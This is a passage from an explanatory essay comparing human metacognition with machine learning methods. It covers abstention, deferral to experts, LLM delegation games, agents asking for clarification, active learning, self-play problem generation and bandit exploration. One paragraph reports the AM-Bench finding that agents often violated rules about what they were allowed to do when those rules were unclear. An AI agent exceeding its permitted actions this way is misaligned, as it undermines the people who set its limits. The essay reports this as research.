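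*Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt into a model's chain of thought, then recorded whether the model answered alone or used a tool. In all 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, doubt led to more tool use than confidence did, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. The written expression of confidence therefore had a causal effect, which Kumaran does not claim for the verbal report. But the changes were hardly more common on problems where they suited the model's real ability. The median share of well-placed changes was 42%, only 2 points better than random selection would give. The models acted on the inserted sentence largely regardless of whether they could solve the problem, much as the students acted on misplaced confidence about Sydney.

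Some newer models choose more accurately which questions to answer. In *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, six models that could delegate questions scored higher on the questions they kept than on the full set, typically by 25 percentage points, and newer models generally did best. No published steering experiment of this kind appears to cover the strongest closed models of late 2026. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders usually have only for open-weight models.

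### Five questions about abstention

The five questions give different answers for a model that abstains and for code that filters a model's answers.

| Question | Code that filters answers | A language model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| What does it monitor? | The probability of an answer, or agreement among repeated answers | An internal state related to confidence, possibly mixed with readiness to commit |
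| What does it regulate? | Whether a user sees a finished answer | Whether it gives an answer |
| Does changing the signal change the outcome? | Yes, by design | Yes in Gemma and Llama models, though in Gemma 3 the change may have acted partly on the choice itself |
| Where is the rule? | In the code | In the trained weights and the prompt |
| Do the results feed back into monitoring? | No | No |

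The model is more like the student with her flashcards than the code is, because the confidence signal and part of the abstention rule are inside the model. Whether an instructed threshold can count as the model's own is a separate dispute. Neither the model nor the code completes the monitoring–control loop in these experiments. The Phase 4 prompt described abstaining as asking an "oracle LLM" for advice, but the trial ended with the request, so the model received no advice to evaluate.

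## Asking for help and gathering information

A model that declines a question does nothing more with it, but a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis usually asks for more information first. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old with arm pain. The questioner learns that the hand hurts most, that the fingers do not change colour in the cold, and that a finger catches painfully when it bends, before diagnosing trigger finger.

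Each reply changes her evidence, so she has to judge again whether she knows enough. This is the step that the abstention experiments lacked:

$$\text{confidence}_1 \rightarrow \text{question} \rightarrow \text{new evidence} \rightarrow \text{confidence}_2 \rightarrow \text{answer or next question}$$

Monkeys that request hints and infants who turn to a parent get new evidence, but so does a polling program that keeps interviewing until its margin of error is small enough. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what prompts the request.

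### Paying for a second look

*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people saw eight coloured shapes for a fifth of a second and judged whether their average colour was more red or more blue. On most trials, they could then give up one point to see an easier version before giving a final answer. They gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for an error.

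Suppose someone has a chance *p* of being right now and expects a chance *q* after a second look. Looking again pays if

$$(10q - 5) - 1 > 10p - 5, \quad \text{that is, when } q - p > 0.1$$

Suppose looking again is worthwhile only if it raises a person's expected accuracy by more than ten percentage points. At 60% confidence, she should look again if she expects to become more than 70% accurate. At 95%, she should answer at once, because even perfect information could add only five points. The reject rule for abstaining uses only her confidence and the payoffs. To decide whether to seek information, she also has to estimate how much it would help. For example, low confidence is no reason to ask if nobody knows the answer.

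People who are less confident are usually also less accurate, so it is hard to tell which of the two leads them to ask for information. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated them by comparing weak evidence, with an average colour close to the boundary between red and blue, and variable evidence, with a wide mix of colours. People were equally accurate in both conditions, but they were less confident and asked for more information more often when the evidence was variable. The experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 found the same.

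This is the same logic as Metcalfe and Finn's illusions of learning, and it has a similar weakness. A jumble of colours might directly prompt a second look, regardless of its effect on confidence.

In the 2019 experiment, accuracy differed slightly between conditions and confidence did not differ reliably, so the experiment did not reproduce the match. It also recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. A classifier was trained to tell high from low confidence on trials where people could not look again, and it then predicted whether people would look again on other trials. It worked only on activity recorded after the initial decision. Desender and colleagues used only trials on which the first response was correct, so the classifier was not just detecting errors. The result is correlational and comes from 15 people.

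### Handing the case to an expert

The simplest AI design is a router. Like the code that hides doubtful answers, it applies a confidence threshold from outside the model, but it sends doubtful cases to a person or a tool. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such system, UALA, which answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold chosen on a small calibration set and uses tools otherwise. This avoids unnecessary calls and keeps irrelevant search results away from questions the model can already answer.

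A fixed threshold ignores whether the person would do any better. In learning to defer, a system learns to answer and to hand over at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier *h* together with a "rejector" *r*, which equals 1 when the system defers. If *y* is the right answer and *m* is the expert's, training aims to minimise

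$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big]$$

This is the share of cases that the classifier and expert get wrong between them. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right:

$$P(m=y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y=k \mid x)$$

The difference shows up in three invented chest X-rays.

| X-ray | Classifier's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Router with an 80% threshold | Best deferral rule |
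|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| B | 70% | 60% | Radiologist | Classifier |
| C | 85% | 95% | Classifier | Radiologist |
| Expected accuracy | | | 78% | 85% |

Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers and give it a score. Training on each example raises the score of the correct label, and also raises the score for deferring if the expert got that example right. The system defers when the score for deferring is at least as high as the score of every label.

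Training the classifier first and adding the comparison afterwards can fail, as Mozannar and Sontag show with an example. Their classifier can only draw a straight line through the data, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Joint training allows it to leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well, so control affects what the classifier learns as well as who answers.

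An expert's accuracy can also change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their system keeps a running record of whether the expert was right on recent cases. With simulated experts, it did consistently better than a system that ignored time. But it receives results only for the cases it hands over, so once it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered.

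This record tracks someone else's reliability. The classifier's confidence in an X-ray may stay the same all day while the decision to defer changes. The radiologist's answer is final, so the classifier never reassesses the case using her opinion.

### The Delegate Game and the Second Chance Game

A language model can decide for itself whether to hand over a task. Asking it how sure it is would be a poor test of this ability, since it may only repeat a familiar phrase. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) followed animal research by looking at what models did rather than what they said about their confidence.

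In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. It first sees how the teammate did on similar questions. The model is not asked to rate its confidence and would gain nothing by doing so. Ackerman checked whether models passed their teammate the questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, after controlling for surface cues such as topic, length and how hard people rate the question.

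Many of the 17 models were more likely to answer questions they had earlier got right, but the link was weak. The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded 0.3 across the four question sets. Correctness is an imprecise measure of confidence, so Ackerman also used the entropy of the answer probabilities, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the options. The correlation between entropy and the decision reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

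Delegating well could have raised team scores considerably. If a model gets half the questions right and knows exactly which, and its teammate gets 60% right whichever questions it receives, the team can score 80%. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better with its teammate than either would have done alone, beating the better of the two by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

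The model never receives the teammate's answer, so the game tests whether it delegates but not how it uses the help. The game does address one objection from the animal studies, that a subject opts out by default when no answer comes to mind. Models could still succeed when they only had to choose between answering and delegating, and never produced an answer.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, but not the answer it gave, and is told that its answer was wrong. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers when told they were wrong with how often they did so when told only that their earlier answer had been lost.

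Many models changed their answers more often after being told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. They might have been picking at random, choosing implausible options or adding noise, each of which would produce a different pattern. On both multiple-choice sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in ways that none of these three explanations could account for. Different models did well in the Delegate Game, which suggests that predicting an answer and judging how likely it is to be right are separate skills.

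These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have delegated more accurately, but Cacioli reports an apparent failure that remains. On each of 72 questions, models could answer for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were good at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards, answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation. But because a hint halved the credit, even one that guaranteed a correct answer would be worth taking only when confidence was below 50%. Sonnet 4.6 got about nine in ten of these questions right, so it may seldom have had a reason to ask.

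### What sets off a tool call

Language models now often work as agents, which carry out long tasks by searching, running code and calling other tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that every search shows the model noticed a gap in its knowledge. The study tested the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function.

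The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the two versions. Adding it on prompts about web searches, databases and email made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it stopped the calls. Without steering, the average probability of a tool call was 85% when the model received a neutral request with the full agent instructions. Most of this tendency came from the template for formatting tool calls. With that template as the only instructions, the probability was close to 100%, even for analysis requests.

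Gong and colleagues varied the wording but not what the model knew, so uncertainty may still act on the same internal direction. Even so, a tool call alone is not evidence of monitoring.

Developers can try to train a model to connect monitoring to control. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model choose at each step between answering, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information and admitting that it cannot help. Training compares several attempts at the same step and favours the better ones. The rule for choosing is then stored in the model's weights rather than in code, as it would be with a router.

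### Asking at the right moment

An agent can ask too many questions or too few, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores both errors. Suppose a task has four missing pieces of information. If an agent asks five questions and two of them each recover a different piece, its precision is 40% and its recall is 50%. The benchmark combines these into a score of 0.44.

When an agent receives information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points during each task, whether or not the agent had asked. On one tool-use benchmark, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was as follows.

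| Missing information arrives | Goal of the task | Input data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that spends a third of the job building the wrong thing has lost most of the benefit of asking. In 300 further sessions, agents could question a simulated user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked in the best window. That is clearly true for questions about goals, but GPT-5.2's first question came early enough on average for an answer about input data to be of some use.

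Agents may also fail to notice that information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses, the software that assembles an agent's context and manages its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear rules about what the agent was allowed to do cut it by only 2 points, but compliance with those rules fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that fully answering every request for clarification would have rescued unfinished work but prevented few of the rule violations. A missing file name stops the work, but an agent can finish a task without noticing that a prohibition is missing.

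How often agents asked for help varied more between harnesses than between models, so a model's uncertainty is only part of the explanation. The same model may ask often in one product and so rarely in another that it seems reckless.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that, in ordinary use, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty but may not be stopping at the right moments. The dolphin also opted out more on hard tones, but it could have done so by learning which tones were hard.

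Extended reasoning seems to help models use the evidence they have more than it helps them notice when they need to gather more. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a task that separates choosing what evidence to collect from drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but only modestly improved the collecting. *Thinking Under Uncertainty*, a study from July 2026, likewise found that thinking improved models' use of the evidence they had, but found no sign that it made them more inclined to seek information.

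### Where the loop closes

| Question | Router | Learning to defer | Language model that asks or delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it monitor? | Confidence in an answer | Its own scores for each label, set against the expert's likely accuracy | Uncertainty in part, along with wording and apparent difficulty |
| What does it regulate? | Who or what handles the case | Who answers and, in training, what the classifier learns | Whether it seeks help or evidence, and what it asks for |
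| Does changing the signal change the outcome? | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes for delegation in Llama-3.3-70B; the studies of clarifying questions did not test it |
| Where is the rule? | In code | In trained weights | In trained weights, the prompt and the harness |
| Do the results feed back into monitoring? | Only if the answer returns to the model | Not for the same case | They can when a reply arrives, but not in the Delegate Game |

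The best causal evidence that uncertainty leads a model to request help comes from delegation, where the model never sees the reply. Agents do see the reply, but the evidence that uncertainty prompts their questions is mostly correlational. Researchers could change an agent's activations to lower its confidence, check whether it asks for help, and then check whether a useful reply raises its confidence and stops further questions.

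## Choosing what to learn from next

Active learning is the branch of machine learning closest to a student deciding which flashcard to study next. The system requests answers to train on, so each answer can change how it handles later cases. A coding agent that asks which file to edit, by contrast, uses the answer only for that job.

Developers use active learning when raw examples are easy to collect but labels, the correct answers, take a lot of work to produce. In speech recognition, for example, a minute of speech can take ten minutes to label word by word and nearly seven hours to label sound by sound (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

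### Train, score, ask, retrain

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out a loop that they called uncertainty sampling.

1. Train a classifier on the few examples that already have labels.
2. Use it to estimate the probability of each label for every unlabelled example.
3. Pick the examples whose labels are least certain and ask a person to label them.
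4. Train a new classifier on all the labelled examples and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the person stops labelling. Lewis and Gale tested the loop on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, training a separate classifier for each of ten topics. All the topics were rare, and the rarest covered only 7 headlines in 10,000. If a topic covers one headline in a thousand, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no examples of it for a classifier to learn from. Lewis and Gale's program started with three headlines on each topic and requested four labels at a time. At best, it matched random sampling with a five-hundredth as many labels.

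Uncertainty sampling saves fewer labels when every category is common. In an example from Settles, a program learned to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 labels, it was 81% accurate with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling.

### Three measures of uncertainty

When there are two possible labels, the least certain example is the one whose probability is nearest 50%. With more labels, there are several ways to measure uncertainty. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability of label *y* for example *x*, and let *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂ be the two most probable labels. The least-confidence rule picks the example whose top label is least probable:

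$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; 1 - P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x)$$

Margin sampling picks the example with the closest contest between the top two labels:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}_2 \mid x)$$

Entropy sampling takes all the labels into account and picks the example whose probabilities are most spread out:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

The rules can disagree. Suppose a classifier sorts news stories into sport, politics and business, and has three unlabelled stories to choose from.

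| Story | Probabilities of the three labels | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49%, 49%, 2% | 51% | 0 points | 1.12 bits |
| B | 46%, 42%, 12% | 54% | 4 points | 1.41 bits |
| C | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50% | 25 points | 1.50 bits |

Margin sampling picks A, the least-confidence rule picks B and entropy sampling picks C.

A language model writes a whole response rather than choosing one label, so it needs a different score. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) uses the model's loss on its own response, a penalty that grows as the model gives that response a lower probability.

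### A coin flip among the examples

None of these measures shows whether a label is uncertain because the learner knows too little or because the label is random. Suppose a spam filter has two equally plausible hypotheses about what counts as spam and can request the label of one of three emails. The first announces a lottery win, the second is a shop's newsletter, and somebody labelled the third by tossing a coin.

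Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, choose the example whose label should reveal most about which hypothesis is right:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

*H* is entropy, *D* is the data so far and θ is a hypothesis. The first term measures how uncertain the label is now. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if the learner knew which hypothesis was true, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by their current probabilities. The difference is the expected information gain.

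| Email | Chance of spam under each hypothesis | Average | Entropy now | Entropy if the hypothesis were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery win | 95% and 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| Newsletter | 90% and 20% | 55% | 0.99 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Coin flip | 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |

Entropy sampling selects the email whose label is a coin flip. The filter learns nothing from that label and would select a similar email next time. Sampling by information gain selects the newsletter instead. If the newsletter is labeled "spam", the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 82%; otherwise, it falls to 11%.

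Houlsby and colleagues tested this with an artificial data set that had a block of noisy examples on the boundary between two classes. Entropy sampling did poorly, as expected. Entropy sampling and information gain make the same choices when labels contain no noise. On many real data sets, entropy sampling did as well as information gain. The coin-flip problem therefore matters only when a good share of the labels are noisy.

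A learner that chooses questions by information gain also has to monitor more than its confidence. It can be 50% confident about both a coin flip and a question it could easily master, so it has to compare the predictions of several hypotheses to tell the two apart.

### Hard examples and learnable ones

Uncertainty sampling resembles discrepancy reduction, the rule that led the student with one minute to spend all of it on *yhdenvertaisuus*. Both rules can waste effort on material that brings little or no progress, such as the emails with unpredictable labels that the spam filter keeps selecting.

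Information gain avoids the coin flips, but it does not consider whether the new knowledge will be useful on a test. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, select examples that should most reduce a model's errors on new data. They start by setting aside some data and training a helper model on it. They then score each remaining example by its reducible loss:

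$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; L[y \mid x; D] - L[y \mid x; D_{\text{ho}}]$$

Reducible loss is the current model's loss on an example's label minus the helper model's loss, which estimates how much of the error training cannot remove. Suppose a mislabelled photo has a loss of 3.0 for the current model and 2.8 for the helper, while an unfamiliar but correctly labelled photo has losses of 1.5 and 0.3. The mislabelled photo has the higher loss, but its reducible loss is only 0.2, compared with 1.2 for the other photo. Selecting by reducible loss therefore picks the photo the model can learn from.

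Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed the labels of about a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A model trained on the hardest images, those with the highest loss, reached 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for selection by reducible loss. The poor result from choosing the hardest images resembles labor in vain in human study. On more than a million clothing photos from the web, training with selection by reducible loss took about 18 times fewer steps than training with random selection and produced a model that was 2 percentage points more accurate.

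This is closer to the region of proximal learning, because the model skips items it has already learned and items it cannot learn. But among the remaining items, Metcalfe and Kornell's learner starts with the smallest gap in her knowledge, while selection by reducible loss starts with the largest gap that training could close, however long that would take. A helper that had mastered *yhdenvertaisuus* would mark the card as learnable, and the student might again spend her whole minute on it. Methods based on learning progress measure how much performance improves with training, so they are closer to the judged rate of learning that Metcalfe and Kornell think people monitor.

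### Where the comparison with a student fails

A student chooses her own flashcards, whereas in Lewis and Gale's loop, separate code sorts the classifier's probabilities and decides which labels to request. Mindermann and colleagues used one small helper model to choose data for 40 training runs across five model designs. This is rather like having a weaker student list the cards that are impossible to learn and giving the same list to 40 others.

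The student also has the answer on the back of the card and decides how long to study it. An active learner has to request the answer, which it does once, and the training procedure then determines how much use it makes of it. Requesting a label is therefore more like a monkey's request for a hint than like extra study. Reducible loss does not fit this part of the comparison either. Calculating it requires the correct label, so it can be used to choose which labeled examples to train on but not which labels to request.

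People may change how they choose what to study when time is short, as Son and Metcalfe's readers did. But uncertainty sampling picks the examples with predicted probabilities closest to 50% whether thirty labels are available or thirty thousand, unless a developer replaces the rule.

### Language models that write their own problems

Some active learners compose their own questions instead of choosing from a pool. Settles describes an early attempt in which a neural network generated images of handwriting for people to label, but many contained no recognisable character. Language models can write intelligible problems, and developers have built training methods that use this ability.

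Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve short programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program returns for a given input. Running the program in Python supplies the correct answer. The model attempts each puzzle several times, and its success rate *s* determines the reward for proposing it:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

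Training then makes the model more likely to propose puzzles that earn a high reward. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4 without using any human-written problems.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. If *p* is the share of attempts that match it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

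$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The Solver trains only on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers match. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1.

| Correct or matching attempts out of ten | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
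| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that they reward moderately difficult puzzles most, but their formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the model almost never solves, and none to impossible ones. R-Zero does favour puzzles of moderate difficulty.

The choice between an outside success count and agreement among the model's own answers matters most when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer nine times and the right answer once. Python would count one success in ten, so Absolute Zero would treat the puzzle as very valuable. In R-Zero, the nine matching answers make the question look almost mastered, and the filter removes it. The Haifa students who felt sure that Sydney was the capital of Australia would likewise have seen no reason to study the question.

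Software does the counting in both methods, so the model never has to judge how hard a problem is. Training the proposer might still teach it something about the solver. With an untrained Challenger, R-Zero's maths average was 45.0, about four points lower than with a trained one. The trained Challenger may have learned which questions are difficult for its Solver, or only which kinds of question are difficult in general.

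R-Zero's gains did not last. The model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the following round, and smaller models peaked earlier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study which argues that such collapse happens by default when either the filter on training data or the link between rewards and reality fails. Python code cannot check answers to open-ended tasks, such as interpreting a metaphor. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a proposer cannot reliably estimate the solver's level without an observable measure of success, so its tasks may swing between trivial and much too hard.

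### Measuring progress instead of difficulty

Practising problems that a learner solves half the time may not help it improve. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes this objection to R-Zero's reward, which measures how confused the solver is but not whether solving the problem would improve its use of tools. *Tool-R0* (2026), which estimates difficulty from repeated attempts, concedes that a task's difficulty may not match how much can be learned from it and suggests tracking learning progress instead.

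Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured progress directly with a method called SOAR. They collected competition maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Absolute Zero would give such problems no reward, because the solver never succeeds. In SOAR, a teacher copy of the model writes sets of 64 easier problems, without seeing the hard ones. A student copy trains on each set for ten steps, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems:

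$$R = \text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}$$

The student then returns to its earlier state, unless recent rewards have been high enough to keep the improved version. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the teacher's problems made the student four times as likely to succeed in a single attempt, though from a very low base. The teacher's problems helped even when most of its own answers were wrong. Rewards based on measured progress worked better than rewards based on the model's own signals, which tended to become unstable or produce repetitive questions.

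Of these methods, SOAR comes closest to using the judged rate of learning. But while the student in the Finnish example only has to sense her progress on a card, SOAR has to train a copy of the model on each candidate set and test it on real problems with known answers. Estimating difficulty also takes a lot of computation. R-Zero's Challenger generates 8,000 candidate questions per round, and answering each one ten times takes 80,000 attempts.

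Designers also set the difficulty of the problems. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the program drops problems that the model solves in all or none of eight attempts, and gives the most weight to those the model solves once or twice. *GASP* (2026) compared a reward that peaked at a 30% success rate on coding problems with one that peaked at 10%. Both did worse than a two-stage curriculum that led from medium problems to hard ones.

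### How much the choosing adds

A model may improve because it trains on more problems, regardless of how it chooses them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by leaving the proposer untrained, so that the model learned only from solving. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score still rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), training on logic puzzles in random order raised accuracy from 31.0% to 41.2%, and ordering them from easy to hard raised it to 44.8%. The designers defined difficulty by the number of people in the puzzle, so even the extra gain from ordering required no monitoring.

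Random choice is a useful comparison because it prevents a model's uncertainty from affecting what it learns from. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in preference training, where a judge marks the better of two responses and the model learns to favour it. The active method picked the prompts on which the model's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses to those prompts to which the model assigned the most different implicit rewards. Judges preferred the trained model's responses only negligibly more often than with random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

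Active selection did help in one fragile case. Gemma-2B sometimes lost much of its general ability with random selection, with an average drop of 9.6 points under one judge, but it stayed steady with active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. That method combined uncertainty about prompts with a preference for clear-cut pairs, so the result does not rule out gains from uncertainty sampling alone.

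They suggest that random choice does well because a modern model already knows a lot and almost any pair of its responses is informative. For Lewis and Gale, by contrast, nearly all the headlines were irrelevant to the topic. Selection helps more when useful examples are rare. It can also do harm by narrowing the data. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) warns that one uncertainty-based method would use its whole budget on the hardest tasks.

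Oh and colleagues' active method still meets the coupling requirement, since entropy determined which prompts the model learned from.

### Five questions about choosing data

| Question | Uncertainty sampling | Absolute Zero and R-Zero | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it monitor? | The probabilities of the possible labels | Checked successes in Absolute Zero; agreement among answers in R-Zero | The change in the student's accuracy |
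| What does it regulate? | Which labels it requests | Which problems the model writes and learns from | Which problems the teacher writes and the student learns from |
| Does changing the signal change the outcome? | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |
| Where is the rule? | In code | In code, which also trains the proposer's weights | In code, which also trains the teacher's weights |
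| Do the results feed back into monitoring? | Yes, after each batch of labels | Yes, in later rounds | Yes, when an improved student replaces the old one |

Lewis and Gale's headline classifier has the complete loop that GPT-4o lacked when it abstained, because each batch of labels changes the probabilities that determine the next request. But the polling program that keeps interviewing until its margin of error is small has this loop too. A stricter requirement could be that the learner itself contain the rule for choosing. The classifier would not meet it, but a trained proposer might partly meet it, because its weights determine which problems it writes, even though outside code supplied the reward.

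## Exploring where value is uncertain

An active learner that requests a label gives up only part of its budget, but learning about an option often means giving up more. Someone who tries a new restaurant misses a dinner she knew she would like, and the new place may be worse. Researchers call choosing the option that looks best "exploitation" and choosing another to learn about it "exploration". They usually study this choice with slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so a problem with several options is called a multi-armed bandit.

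### Two rules for choosing

Suppose a diner scores her meals out of 100. After six visits to a noodle bar, she expects a score of 60, and the standard deviation of that estimate is 2 points. From what she has heard, she expects a new Georgian restaurant to score 55, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 10 points. If she always chooses the restaurant with the higher estimate, she will never learn whether the Georgian food is better.

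The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. If *Q*(*k*) is the estimated value of option *k*, σ(*k*) the standard deviation of that estimate and *c* the weight of the bonus, she chooses

$$a = \arg\max_k \; \big[Q(k) + c\,\sigma(k)\big]$$

With *c* = 1, her next two dinners go as follows.

1. The noodle bar gets 60 + 2 = 62 and the Georgian restaurant 55 + 10 = 65, so she tries the Georgian restaurant.
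2. The meal scores only 45. Single meals there vary with a standard deviation of 5, so she gives the new score a weight of 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8 and lowers her estimate from 55 to 47.
3. She now knows more about the restaurant, and the standard deviation of her estimate falls from 10 to 4.5.
4. The Georgian restaurant gets 47 + 4.5 = 51.5, so she goes back to the noodle bar.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses a random draw instead of a bonus.

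1. She draws one value at random from her belief about each restaurant. Before the bad meal, the draws might be 61 for noodles and 52 for Georgian food on one night, and 59 and 66 on another.
2. She goes wherever the draw is higher, so she eats noodles on the first night and Georgian food on the second.
3. She updates her belief about that restaurant and draws again next time.

If her beliefs are bell curves and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, her chance of choosing the Georgian restaurant is

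$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{55-60}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2}}\right) = 31\%$$

After the bad meal, it drops to 0.4%. The two rules respond differently when her uncertainty changes but her estimates stay at 60 and 55.

| Standard deviation: noodles, Georgian | UCB choice | Chance of Georgian under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | Georgian | 31% |
| 2 and 2 | Noodles | 4% |
| 10 and 10 | Noodles | 36% |

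Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, choices depend on how much more uncertain one option is than the other, which researchers call directed exploration. Under Thompson sampling, choices become more random as the options' combined uncertainty grows, which they call random exploration.

Random choice does not always involve monitoring, however. The softmax rule, also used to turn a language model's scores into token probabilities, depends only on the estimated values. A diner using it would try the Georgian restaurant equally often whether the standard deviation of her estimate was 2 or 10.

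### Novelty bonuses and the noise trap

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards how valuable each action is. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates these values, usually giving one number per action with no standard deviation. Training several networks from different starting points provides a measure of uncertainty, which is how much their estimates disagree. If five networks value a move at 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60, the agent can add their spread to the average, as in UCB. Alternatively, it can pick one network at random and follow it for a while, which approximates Thompson sampling.

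Another remedy is to give the agent a bonus reward for observations that are new or hard to predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018), agents trained on this bonus alone, without the games' own rewards, learned to play many Atari games.

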